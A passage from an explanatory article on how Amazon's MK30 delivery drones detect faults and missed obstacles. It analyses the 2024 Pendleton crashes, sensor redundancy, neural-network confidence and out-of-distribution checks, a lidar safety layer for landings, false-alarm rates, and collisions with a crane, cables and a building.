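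The monitor could average ten comparisons, which takes a second and reduces the standard error to 0.5 metres. It could then use a threshold of 2.5 metres, which would detect the 15-foot error almost every time and cause very few false alarms. But averaging only reduces errors that vary from one reading to the next. If the air pressure has changed since launch, the barometer will be wrong by a similar amount in all ten readings.

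If the drone has two computers but only one lidar, both computers receive the same false reading when the lidar fails. If the lidar falsely reads zero, the difference between the computers' inputs is also zero, so no threshold can detect the fault. When two different sensors share part of their error, comparing them can reveal only the part they don't share.

### The MK30's monitoring computer

In late 2024, soon after the MK30 entered service, Amazon said the drone has "a separate monitoring computer that tracks the primary flight control algorithm". If this computer detects an anomaly in flight, it can immediately transfer control to a backup controller and send the drone home. Amazon also says that redundant flight-critical systems "ensure no single point of failure can cause loss of control of the drone".

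Amazon's monitoring computer, transfer of control and backup controller resemble the monitor, switch and recovery function in ASTM's standard. Amazon does not explain what counts as an anomaly, or whether the monitoring computer has its own sensors or runs different software from the primary computer.

The failures a monitor can detect depend on what it checks. The monitoring computer might check that a flight control algorithm's commands are right for its inputs. That would detect a faulty processor but miss a false altitude reading. If the reading indicates that a flying drone is on the ground, a command to stop the motors is right for that input. The monitor might instead use other sensors to check whether the drone is where the algorithm places it, which could detect the false altitude.

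Amazon's tests of the backup controller don't show whether a separate monitor can notice when the primary flight computer is working with a false input, because the tests disable that computer instead.

### Two crashes in four minutes

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 delivery drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, gives the fullest public account. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. It cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet.

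According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, faulty lidar readings led the software to register that the drones had landed, so it shut down the propellers, as it would after a normal landing. The NTSB's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* (accident number WPR25LA063) gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Neither account mentions a broken motor or a failed computer.

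Both drones were close to 197 feet, the height at which an MK30 begins its vertical landing in ESA's flight profile. The software may have started checking for a touchdown when it entered the landing phase, although the published accounts do not establish this. ESA's profile allows 35 seconds for the rest of the descent, so a simple timing check could have shown that the drones had not had time to land.

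A second altitude source should also have made the error easy to detect. A barometer set to zero at the pad before launch would have read roughly 66 metres when the first drone shut down. Unknown ground height limits a barometer in a customer's yard, but these drones were returning to base.

The monitor would have needed to block the shutdown command rather than react to the fall. Without air resistance, an object falls 66 metres in less than four seconds and reaches about 36 metres per second. A monitor triggered by an abnormal descent rate would have had to restart six motors and stop the fall in the time remaining.

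### The conflict over rain

Published accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg reports that both drones were flying through light rain and that the NTSB found the software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

The accident record does not establish whether rain played a part. The probable cause does not mention rain, and the NTSB lists daylight and visual meteorological conditions, which depend on visibility and distance from cloud and can include light rain.

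Bloomberg's explanation also seems to have come from more than one source. According to Drone News Africa, Bloomberg had reported months before its article about the NTSB documents that Amazon itself had traced the crash to a software problem related to light rain. The accounts may conflict because Amazon staff described a local shower to investigators, while the final report relied on a weather station that recorded none. That is speculation, and FLYING's account of the final report is a good reason not to treat rain as an established cause.

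The accounts do agree that a software update led to false altitude readings and that the drones then lost power. Both drones had the update and flew in the same weather. Even if rain did not contribute, the update is enough to explain why they failed in the same way within minutes. Either way, a spare lidar of the same type running the same software might have given the same false reading.

Amazon says it sprayed the MK30 with water at different angles and pressures and submerged spinning motors, because the drone had to operate safely in light rain. Those tests could not have covered an error that a later software update introduced, unless Amazon repeated them with the new software.

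### The contact switches on the older drone

The MK27, the model before the MK30, also detected landings with two metal prongs that stuck out from its underside and moved inwards when the drone touched the ground. Aircraft landing gear often uses similar sensors, called squat switches. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the MK27's navigation system confirmed a landing only if at least two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, indicated one.

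Amazon removed the switches when it designed the MK30. Claims Journal suggests possible reasons, including cost, weight and the MK30's dropping packages from the air instead of landing in customers' yards. Amazon has not confirmed any of them.

Under the reported two-of-three rule, a false zero from the lidar could not have confirmed a landing by itself. At 217 feet, neither switch would have been touching anything, so the vote should have been two to one against a landing unless a switch had also failed. The switches were also a good example of sensor diversity, because dust or rain that disrupts a lidar's readings does not normally push in a metal prong.

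Amazon disputes that conclusion. Its spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

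Kudrna is right that nobody can be certain what would have happened. The update might have changed the voting software too, and mud or ice could jam both switches, which would then outvote a correct lidar. But if Bloomberg's source described the rule correctly, working switches would have blocked this error. Her general claim about the MK30's reliability does not refute this, because a drone can be more reliable overall and still lack a safeguard that its predecessor had.

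### Why did the monitoring computer not prevent the crashes?

The public record does not show whether the MK30's monitoring computer was active on these test flights, what it measured that day, or whether it issued a warning. Any explanation of why it apparently gave no warning is therefore an inference.

The simplest explanation is that the monitoring computer used the same lidar reading as the primary computer. Both would then have concluded that the drone was on the ground, and a comparison would have found no difference. Alternatively, the monitoring computer may have had better information but checked only whether the primary computer was following its own rules, which it apparently was. Or it may have stopped checking once the drone entered its landed state. Many checks make sense only in flight, so designers have a reason to switch them off on the ground.

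The monitor could also have detected the error but acted too late or lacked the authority to keep the motors running. Engineers would need the recorded inputs and outputs of both computers to tell these cases apart.

The crashes count against Amazon's claim about single points of failure, at least as a customer would understand it, because one false altitude indication was apparently enough to make a drone lose control. Amazon could reply that the claim covers failed parts, not software errors. That would make the claim much narrower, because a drone with two of every part can still crash when all of them work as programmed.

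### Other aircraft that lost power in flight

Other automatic aircraft have switched to a ground state while still in the air. In June 2019, a prototype passenger aircraft, the Aurora PAV, was making an automatic landing in Manassas, Virginia. The NTSB found that the aircraft vibrated more strongly than in the measurements engineers had used to set the ground-sensing threshold. The vibration triggered the ground-sensing system, and the autopilot entered "ground" mode and reduced the rotor speed. This sensor measured a real vibration, but the software interpreted it as contact with the ground.

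A British accident shows how the same kind of mode change can disable a monitor. In March 2025, an eight-motor cargo drone, the Phoenix Wings Orca, was flying from a farm to a field beside a hospital in Coventry. A safety pilot at the hospital had a handheld controller with a switch to arm or disarm the drone. Disarming cuts power to the motors so that people can approach the drone after it lands. The controller was set to "disarm" as the drone flew within range, and the motors lost power within a second.

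The manufacturer had anticipated that a drone might meet a disarmed controller in flight. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *PW Orca* (2025), the drone was supposed to ignore a disarm signal unless it had first detected the switch moving from disarm to arm and back again. In November 2024, a software update added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches from the controller's signal. The filter defeated this protection, and the manufacturer did not repeat its test of the situation after the update.

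The Orca also had a monitor that should have opened a parachute if the drone descended faster than 2,000 feet per minute. The drone reached about 3,000 feet per minute, but no parachute opened because the disarm command had disabled the monitor along with the motors. The drone, which weighed 38.9 kilograms at take-off, fell from 60 metres into woodland open to the public, but nobody was hurt.

The manufacturer stated in its manual that the parachute worked only while the software was armed, but the AAIB reports that the operator had not realised what this meant in flight. The manufacturer has since corrected the filter and is considering a change to prevent manual disarming of the drone in the air. A safer design for delivery drones would keep the monitor running until a separate sensor confirms that the drone has landed.

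A check on a single part can also trigger a response without accounting for its effect on the whole aircraft. In October 2025, an experimental electric aircraft, the Air VEV Zero 2, lost control near an airport in Florida. The NTSB (2025) concluded that one rear motor probably shut down because a manoeuvre caused a spike in its current. The motors next to it then had to carry more load and shut down too. The front motors kept producing thrust, so the aircraft pitched up abruptly. If each motor shut down to protect itself, a monitor for the whole aircraft might have let a motor overheat to keep the aircraft flying.

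### The 2025 pause and the fix

Amazon kept delivering to customers for about a month after the Pendleton crashes. It paused the service on 17 January 2025, but said the crashes were "not the primary reason", according to Drone News Africa. Because the crashed drones were testing a software upgrade, the drones serving customers may have been running an older version, but Amazon has not published which version they used.

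Amazon said it was improving the fleet because of the dust around Phoenix, and wrote that it had "never experienced an actual safety issue with it". Two of its drones had already crashed with false altitude readings, so the statement can be true only if it refers to dust or to customer flights, not to altitude errors in general.

A rare dust error matters more in a large fleet. Prime Air drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Amazon figures reported in Mint. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a million flights would happen about twice a year.

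Testing continued during the pause, and on 21 February 2025 an MK30 in Pendleton hit a cart that staff had placed in the delivery area. According to the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the drone came to rest on the ground, made an unplanned vertical ascent, began to oscillate and then crashed. Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident, and the NTSB attributed the loss of control to the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

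That finding does not explain why the drone took off again after landing. The software may not have registered the landing, which would be the reverse of the December error, or it may have continued with the climb that normally follows a delivery. Damage from the cart might also have affected a sensor. The published report does not give enough detail to choose between these explanations.

On 12 March, the FAA approved a demonstration test plan that covered numerous software updates, including changes to the altitude-sensing systems, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. At the end of the month, Amazon announced that deliveries had resumed. It cited more than 5,000 test flights but did not specify how many used the new altitude software or took place in rain or dust. Its published totals are also hard to reconcile. Amazon reported more than 6,300 flights and 1,070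 hours in late 2024, then 5,166 flights and 1,300 hours during the pause.

Kudrna later said that the company now used "multiple sensor inputs" to prevent false readings from causing crashes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. Claims Journal reports a stronger claim from her, that this eliminated the possibility of an errant lidar reading causing an accident. She declined to describe how the system works.

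Using several inputs is the right kind of fix for a false zero from one sensor. How much it helps depends on which sensors Amazon added and what the software does when they disagree. A barometer or a thrust check could expose a false lidar reading caused by dust or rain, but a camera is affected by the same conditions. The software needs a safe response to disagreement, such as keeping the motors running until a second source confirms the landing. Amazon has not published either detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether the MK30 now has an independent check on its altitude or only more readings that could all be wrong at the same time.

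## How can a missed obstacle be caught when the main system sees nothing?

When a camera system misses a cable, the flight software receives a list of obstacles without the cable on it, just as it would over a clear yard. A monitor can compare a false altitude with another value, but a missed cable leaves no value to compare. To catch the miss, the monitor needs its own evidence that something is there, or a reason to distrust the list.

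### Why a miss gives no warning

A typical object detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and draws boxes around possible objects. Each box has a label, such as "person" or "tree", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, perhaps 0.5, so that the drone doesn't stop for shadows.

Sometimes the network proposes a box around a real obstacle but gives it a score of 0.3, so the software discards it. At other times the network proposes no box at all, and there is no low score for a monitor to check because the network scores only the boxes it proposes.

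Thin objects are especially easy to miss. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and its image is 1,920 pixels wide. At 10 metres, each pixel covers about a centimetre, so a cable one centimetre thick appears as a line one pixel wide. At 30 metres, the cable fills only a third of a pixel, and its colour blends into the lawn behind it.

A network that misses a cable in one image of a yard will probably miss it in the next, because consecutive images show the same cable against the same grass in the same light. More images therefore help less than they would if the errors were independent. At ten images a second, an MK30 would take 270 during its descent into the yard. With an independent 50 percent chance of detecting the cable in each image, the network would almost never miss it in all of them.

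### What a confidence score measures

A network that sorts images into classes usually calculates a raw score for each class, then converts the raw scores into confidence scores with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for class i, and the sum covers all the classes. If a network judging a landing spot gives "clear" a raw score of 5 and "blocked" a raw score of 1, its confidence in "clear" is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹), or about 98 percent.

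The network's 98 percent confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw scores, not on whether the image resembles anything in the training data. A pond covered in leaves might produce the same raw scores as a lawn, and the confidence would still be 98 percent. The two confidence scores must add up to 100 percent, so the network cannot give both classes a low one.

Training tends to make the problem worse. The usual training method penalises a correct answer unless the network gives it full confidence, so the network learns to produce scores close to 1, even on some images it gets wrong.

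Engineers can calibrate the confidence scores on a separate set of images so that about 98 percent of answers with a score of 0.98 are correct. This calibration holds only for similar images, and even then about 2 percent of those answers are wrong. A service that relied on one such answer per delivery would get about 120 wrong answers in 6,000 deliveries. A monitor that intervened only when confidence was low would miss all of them, because they have the same high score as the correct answers.

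### Recognising unfamiliar images

A monitor can instead check whether an image resembles the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. One method uses the feature vector, a list of numbers in which the network summarises an image before giving its answer. Engineers calculate the average vector for the training images, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how the features normally vary. The monitor then measures how far a new image's vector, f, lies from the average:

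d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in features that hardly varied during training. If d exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats the network's answer as unreliable. Another method runs several separately trained networks on the same image and checks whether they agree.

These methods suit changes that affect the whole image, such as fog, snow, a dirty lens or the afternoon light that Collins Aerospace used to test its runway monitor. A missed cable is harder to catch because a line one pixel wide across an ordinary suburban lawn barely changes the feature vector. The monitor would classify the image as familiar even though the network had missed the cable.

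Rejecting safe yards could be expensive. On the first snowy morning of the year, the monitor might reject every yard in a city, even though most had no obstacles. It detects conditions in which the main system is more likely to miss an obstacle, so it works best alongside a detector that can find the obstacle itself.

### Measuring shapes

A second obstacle detector only has to establish that something solid, such as a crane, is in the drone's path, without recognising what it is. Lidar, radar and stereo cameras can all measure distance, and a short program with fixed rules can turn those distances into a list of obstacles. Engineers can analyse such a program much more fully than a neural network and work out which objects it will always detect.

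Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, designed a safety layer of this kind for air taxis, which are passenger aircraft that take off and land vertically. Sha, who described the original Simplex architecture, is one of the co-authors. The aircraft's learned software flies it normally, and the safety layer can overrule that software during a landing as follows:

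1. A lidar under the aircraft turns ten times a second and measures distances at every degree of rotation, with several lasers at different angles.
2. The program calculates the slope between the points that neighbouring lasers hit. On flat ground the slope barely changes. If it changes by more than a set angle, the program marks an obstacle.
3. This method assumes that the laser pointing straight down hits the ground, so it cannot find an object directly below. The program therefore compares the measured distance straight down with the distance it expects from the aircraft's altitude. If the measurement is too short, something is on or above the landing spot.
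4. The program checks whether the learned software's list covers each obstacle, as seen from the aircraft. If not, it records a fault.
5. It then checks whether the obstacle is in the landing path or could move into it. If there is no risk of collision, the landing continues.
6. If there is a risk, the safety layer stops the aircraft and makes it hover. It acts only when the aircraft is close to the last point at which it can stop, which gives the learned software time to find the obstacle and steer around it.
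7. The learned software regains control if it detects the obstacle or the obstacle moves away. Otherwise a person has to help the aircraft land.

The safety layer can guarantee detection only of objects large enough for two neighbouring measurements to hit them:

Minimum size = 2 × θ × (π ÷ 180) × R

Here θ is the largest gap between neighbouring measurements, in degrees, and R is the distance to the object. With a gap of one degree, the program can guarantee to find an object one metre across from 28.6 metres away. The aircraft must therefore always fly slowly enough to stop within that distance, because an obstacle might be just beyond it. The highest safe speed is:

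v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the longest delay between a measurement and the start of braking, and D is the guaranteed detection distance. The speed limit is 8.1 metres per second if a is 1.34 metres per second squared and L is assumed to be half a second.

The low braking figure is for the paper's worst case, with a wind of 6 metres per second, 10 percent extra mass and two failed engines. Conditions are usually better, so Bansal and colleagues let the aircraft estimate its available braking in flight. The controller compares the aircraft's predicted and actual speeds to estimate disturbances such as wind. The safety layer then uses the lowest braking estimate from a recent period, which averaged 4.25 metres per second squared in the simulations. That raises the speed limit in the example to 13.6 metres per second.

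The paper acknowledges a weakness in the faster method. If a gust or an engine failure suddenly reduces the available braking, the aircraft may already be flying too fast for the new limit. Until it slows down, it could hit an obstacle that appears at the edge of the detection range.

### What the air taxi simulations established

The team connected CARLA, a driving simulator, to a NASA model of an air taxi and started each landing from a height of 100 metres. With nothing in the way, estimating the braking in flight made the landing 34 percent faster than assuming the worst case. When an obstacle was 50 metres up, the aircraft stopped in time whether the obstacle was directly below it or two metres to one side. When the obstacle was three metres to one side, outside the landing path, the aircraft landed normally. None of the simulations ended in a collision.

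These are good results for stopping in time, but the simulations did not include any learned software. The team assumed that such software had missed every obstacle the safety layer found, so the simulations could not measure how often the safety layer would wrongly contradict a working neural network.

The guarantee also depends on the lidar. Rain and fog shorten its range, and the design doesn't cover surfaces that are transparent or absorb almost all the laser light. The check for objects directly below also needs a correct altitude. If the altitude reads 15 feet too high, the distance to the ground seems 15 feet too short, and the aircraft stops for an obstacle that doesn't exist, which happens to be safe. An altitude that reads two metres too low is worse, because it can hide an object two metres tall on the landing spot.

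Wires are the greatest weakness for a delivery drone. With measurements one degree apart, the formula guarantees detection of a one-centimetre-thick cable only within 29 centimetres. A laser may hit the cable sooner, but designers cannot count on that. Even with the better braking figure, a drone could fly no faster than about half a metre per second and still stop in time, but on ESA's profile an MK30 climbs out of a yard at about 1.9 metres per second.

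A lidar with measurements a tenth of a degree apart would extend the distance to 2.9 metres. By the same formula, a drone could then stop from about 3.2 metres per second if the cable reflects enough light. The lidar would also have to point up during the climb, while the one in the air taxi design points down.

### Detecting other aircraft

Other aircraft move, so detect and avoid has to work at much longer ranges. The drone must notice an aircraft, track it for long enough to estimate its velocity, predict how close the two will come, and manoeuvre if that is too close. If both keep to a straight line at constant speed, they will be closest after this time:

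t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

Here r and v are the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the drone. Suppose an aircraft and a drone are 1,650 metres apart and flying straight towards each other, the aircraft at 60 metres per second and the drone at 30. They will meet in about 18 seconds.

Many aircraft are easy to detect because they broadcast their position over a radio system called ADS-B. But AOPA, the US pilots' association, says more than 17,000 aircraft in the country have no electrical system and so can't be fitted with an ADS-B transmitter. It adds that the signals can be unreliable at low altitude. To detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, a drone needs its own sensors or sensors on the ground.

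A learned camera system can miss a distant aircraft for the same reasons that it misses a cable. Zipline, which flies medical and retail deliveries, puts microphones on its drones to listen for other aircraft. Software can work out a sound's direction from the slight differences in when it reaches each microphone. Darkness, glare and a confusing visual background do not affect the sound, so the microphones are a good example of diversity. A neural network that picks out engine noise can still miss some aircraft, but probably not the same ones as a network that uses cameras.

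Sound takes almost six seconds to travel two kilometres, and an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers about 350 metres in that time. The software has to correct for this delay and filter out the noise of the drone's own propellers. Microphones also can't detect an unpowered glider, a crane or a cable, so they can't replace an obstacle detector.

The industry disagrees over whether drones need such sensors. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. According to AOPA, only drones in the controlled airspace around busier airports would have to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting. The association's formal response (AOPA, 2025) repeats its earlier recommendation that all drones flying beyond their operators' sight have some form of detect and avoid.

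Amazon agrees with the pilots. In March 2026 it left the Commercial Drone Alliance, a trade group that wants crewed aircraft to broadcast their position at low altitude instead. Daleo's *Amazon Breaks From Commercial Drone Industry on Safety* reports that the alliance considers sensors that detect non-broadcasting aircraft too expensive and not strictly necessary. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that Wing also opposes making them compulsory, because they would add weight and complexity without enough benefit in every use. Amazon replies that drones also need these sensors to detect birds, kites and other unexpected obstacles.

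To support its position, Amazon wrote in the letter announcing its departure, quoted in The Star's *Amazon unit withdraws from drone trade group, raises safety concerns* (2026), that its system had avoided two potential mid-air collisions in more than 70,000 flights. At 6,000 flights a day, that rate would mean one such manoeuvre about every six days. But two events are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 10,000 flights to one in 290,000.

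The figure is newer and more realistic evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't come from a controlled test, and it counts only the aircraft that the drones detected. Measuring how many they missed would require an independent record of every aircraft that came close. Judging how useful the system is would also require a count of needless manoeuvres.

### How many false alarms are acceptable?

A monitor for missed obstacles has to be sensitive because misses are dangerous. But nearly every flight has no misses, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correct ones.

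Suppose a fleet makes 6,000 flights a day, and its main system misses a dangerous obstacle on one flight in 100,000. The monitor catches 95 percent of these misses and raises a false alarm on one flight in 1,000. All three rates are assumptions.

Needless interventions = 6,000 ÷ 1,000 = 6 a day

Useful interventions = 6,000 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95 = 0.057 a day, or one about every 18 days

The monitor would therefore intervene needlessly about 105 times for every time it was right. It would still be valuable, because it would cut the fleet's dangerous misses from about 22 a year to about one. But anyone who reviewed its alarms would find that almost all were false, and might be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

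| False-alarm rate | Needless interventions per day | Needless interventions per useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 flights | 60 | about 1,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 6 | about 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 0.6 | about 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.06 | about 1 |

Whether six needless interventions a day are acceptable depends on what the drone does next. If each one makes it land in an unfamiliar place, and one such landing in 105 does as much harm as hitting an obstacle, the false alarms cancel out the benefit. If the drone only pauses for a few seconds and checks again, the false alarms do little harm. A designer can therefore use a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for abandoning the delivery.

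Even a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 flights is hard to meet. A monitor that checks for obstacles ten times a second would make about 610 checks during an MK30's 61-second visit to a yard. If errors were independent, meeting the limit would allow only one false alarm in about 610,000 checks. Requiring three detections in a row would remove many brief errors but delay the alarm by a fraction of a second.

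Amazon's accident record suggests that the assumed miss rate is plausible. The company said in November 2026 that it had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages that year, and press reports describe two MK30 drones hitting obstacles on customer flights in the same period. The real number of collisions may be higher. The FAA told WXYZ that operators must report incidents that involve serious injury or more than $500 in damage to property other than the drone (*Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*). An MK30 could therefore brush a tree without Amazon having to report it.

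### Three layers and four obstacles

Amazon has three layers of protection against obstacles. The drone plans its route with a map, people on the ground look for new obstructions, and onboard sensors should detect whatever the other two have missed. According to CNN, Amazon claims the MK30 can "navigate around obstacles like trampolines or clotheslines" that satellite images may not show. In four places since October 2025, all the layers that applied have failed to catch an obstacle.

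| Obstacle | Map | Ground scan | Onboard sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Tolleson, Arizona, 1 October 2025 | Crane went up that morning | Took place before the crane went up | Two drones hit the crane |
| Cable, Waco, Texas, 18 November 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Drone hit the cable while climbing |
| Apartment building, Richardson, Texas, February 2026 | Unknown, but a building is easy to map | Not needed for a building already on the map | Drone hit the building |
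| Cable, Huntington Woods, Michigan, 20 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Drone hit the cable while climbing |

A drone can hit an obstacle that its sensors detected if it reacts too late, chooses the wrong manoeuvre or cannot control its movement, so a collision does not prove that the sensors missed the obstacle.

### The crane at Tolleson

The Tolleson strikes have the most detailed public record. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA*, an independent website's copy of the NTSB's factual report, describes how the ground scan missed the crane. The mobile crane arrived at a building site at 5:30 a.m. Amazon's ground crews normally scan the area from a rooftop in the morning and again around midday. Their first scan that day, at about 6:58, found no obstructions. The crane went up after the scan, between 7:30 and 8:00.

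The crane had been standing for about two hours when the first drone hit it at about 9:49, and the next scan was still about two hours away. Amazon's crews had apparently followed their procedure, but two scans a day cannot protect drones from an obstacle that takes half an hour to put up.

The drone was flying at its planned height of about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. The recording ends 150 feet west of the crane, with the drone still heading east. At cruising speed, it was less than two seconds from impact, and the published summary mentions no turn, climb or braking to avoid the crane. Based on the braking figures from the earlier boundary example, it would have needed almost 420 feet to stop. If its sensors detected the boom at all, they probably did so too late for it to stop in time.

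The operator also estimated that the drones hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet, well below the height in the flight data. The NTSB's report does not explain the difference. Either an altitude error on the drone or a poor estimate from the ground could account for it.

The second collision was easier to prevent. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* records that the second drone left the base at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after data from the first one stopped. It took a similar route at the same height and hit the crane at about 9:58, while the operator was still dealing with the first collision.

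The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 feet in its last four seconds of data. FLYING notes that the drop may have happened before or after the impact. It seems more likely that the impact came first, because the drone was flying east and its last recorded position is 160 feet east of the crane. A free fall of about 140 feet would also take about three seconds, which fits within the four seconds of data.

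A simple monitor for the whole fleet could have stopped the second flight. If a drone disappears mid-flight, the dispatch software can hold every launch on the same route until someone finds out why. Many of these holds would prove unnecessary, since drones also lose their data links for harmless reasons, but each would only delay some packages. The published record does not show when Amazon's staff learned of the first collision or whether they had such a rule.

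Amazon said its drones were not at fault and planned to resume flights two days after the crash, according to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. AOPA declined to speculate about the cause but told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists".

Amazon and AOPA could both be right. Two drones are very unlikely to develop separate random faults and hit the same crane nine minutes apart, so AOPA has good reason to look for a shared cause. But that cause need not be a malfunction. Perhaps every sensor worked as designed but could not detect a thin lattice boom early enough at cruising speed. In that case Amazon's statement would be true, but the drones would have been relying on maps and ground crews to avoid cranes. Amazon's remedy, more inspections by people, fits that explanation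 and leaves the onboard layer unchanged.

AOPA also has an interest, because it wants drone companies, not pilots, to pay for detection equipment. A drone might detect cranes better than aircraft, or the reverse, but neither a crane nor an aircraft without a transmitter broadcasts its position, so the drone has to find both with its own sensors.

The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause. According to Unmanned Airspace, the NTSB classified its investigation of the collision as Class 3, in which investigators look for the safety issues behind an accident.

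### The building in Richardson

In February 2026 an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas. A resident was filming it because she had never seen one in operation. According to Ryan in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, she said the drone moved slowly towards the building before pieces fell off and it crashed. Smoke rose from the wreckage, but the fire department reported no fire and little damage to the building.

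This crash may have little in common with the earlier cable and crane strikes, although FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* linked them. A building is large, solid and permanent, so it should be on the map, and even a crude geometric detector should find it. If the witness was right about the speed, the drone also had time to stop. At 2 metres per second, with the same delay and braking as before, it would have needed about 1.5 metres.

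This makes a small or late detection an unlikely explanation. The drone may have miscalculated its position, since buildings reflect satellite signals, or its software may have detected the wall and failed to act on it. A mechanical or control problem unrelated to perception may also have caused it to drift. Amazon said it was investigating, but the published accounts give no cause.

### Two cables, a year apart

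A video of the Waco strike shows the cable catching one of the drone's six propellers before the motors shut down, according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. Amazon said, "This was not a crash," explaining that the drone had made a safe contingent landing as designed. It also said it had reported the incident to the FAA, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025).

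The fallback landing may well have worked after the collision, but that doesn't explain why the drone hit the cable. From Amazon's account, we know what the drone hit and when, but not whether its sensors detected the cable beforehand.

The Huntington Woods strike a year later ended worse, with the drone on a garage and tangled in power lines. Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026) reports that the local electricity company, DTE, had to disconnect a supply line temporarily so Amazon could remove the drone, and that the recovery took about three hours.

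The FAA's preliminary report does not identify a cause. Michael Healander, who runs the drone-traffic company Airspace Link, told WXYZ that some places at low altitude "aren't mapped well enough". To prevent another such crash, he suggested more detection on the drone itself. His company works with Amazon's drone traffic, but he was speaking generally and did not claim to know what had gone wrong.

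Better maps would help with permanent cables, but a thin line to a single house is hard to find in satellite images and can change whenever a resident switches internet provider. Onboard sensing is the only layer that can check the yard at the moment of delivery. Amazon's current claim about clotheslines and Wilke's earlier claim about wires both cover objects about as thin as these cables. The two cable strikes show that the protection can fail, but not how many cables MK30s have avoided.

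Both drones descended safely into the yard and hit the cable only while climbing out. If they had climbed back along the same path, they should have missed a stationary cable again. A simple monitor could therefore store the descent path and intervene if the drone strays too far from it while climbing, without having to detect the cable.

Such a monitor would not catch everything. A gust could push the drone sideways, an error in its position could make the stored path wrong, or something could move into the path during the delivery. The drone may also have passed so close to the cable on the way down that a small drift was enough to cause a collision. Investigators could test this by comparing the drone's descent and climb with the cable's position.

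## What can the drone do once the monitor has acted?

When a monitor finds a fault in a warehouse robot, it can cut power to the wheels and the robot stops where it is. A drone in flight would fall, because its motors hold it up. Any other fallback needs some part of the aircraft to keep working, and every option puts someone at some risk.

### Why "off" is dangerous

The NTSB lists the MK30's maximum weight as 82 pounds, or 37.2 kilograms. If all its motors stop while it is hovering, and air resistance is ignored, two short formulas describe the fall:

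Fall time = √(2h ÷ g)

Impact energy = m × g × h

Here h is the height, m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.

| Height | Fall time | Impact speed | Impact energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m (package release) | 0.9 s | 9 m/s | 1.5 kJ |
| 66 m (first Pendleton crash, December 2024) | 3.7 s | 36 m/s | 24 kJ |
| 115 m (highest point of ESA's flight profile) | 4.8 s | 47 m/s | 42 kJ |

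Many regulations still use 80 joules as the limit for fatal injuries, according to the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Final Report No. 2390*. A fall from 66 metres delivers 300 times that energy, and even a fall from the package-release height delivers 18 times as much.

Designers therefore arrange fallbacks from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Fallback | What must still work | Height and time needed | Who is at risk |
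|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller and return to base | Motors, battery, position and height estimates | Little height, several minutes | People under the route home |
| Flight after a motor failure | The other motors, with thrust to spare, and a fast controller | Some height to recover, then several minutes | People under the route home |
| Safe contingent landing | Most motors, battery, height estimate, obstacle detection | About a minute from cruising flight | People and animals near an unprepared spot |
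| Parachute | Release mechanism, its power supply, ropes and canopy | Enough height for the canopy to open | Anyone downwind |
| Motor cut-off | A working switch | No preparation, 3.7 s of falling from 66 m | Anyone below or ahead |

### Flying home on the backup controller

A backup controller can take over with little disturbance if the fault is confined to the main computer. Amazon says it tests this switchover in vertical and horizontal flight, just after launch and at the moment of delivery. It does not say how often the switchover succeeded or how much height the drone lost.

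The disadvantage of going home is the time it takes. In 2022 Amazon planned for drones to fly up to 7 miles (11 kilometres) from their station, according to the Bloomberg investigation *‘Overpromised and underdelivered’* (Soper and Day, 2022). At the MK30's cruising speed, the return from that distance would take about six minutes, during which the drone might have no second backup.

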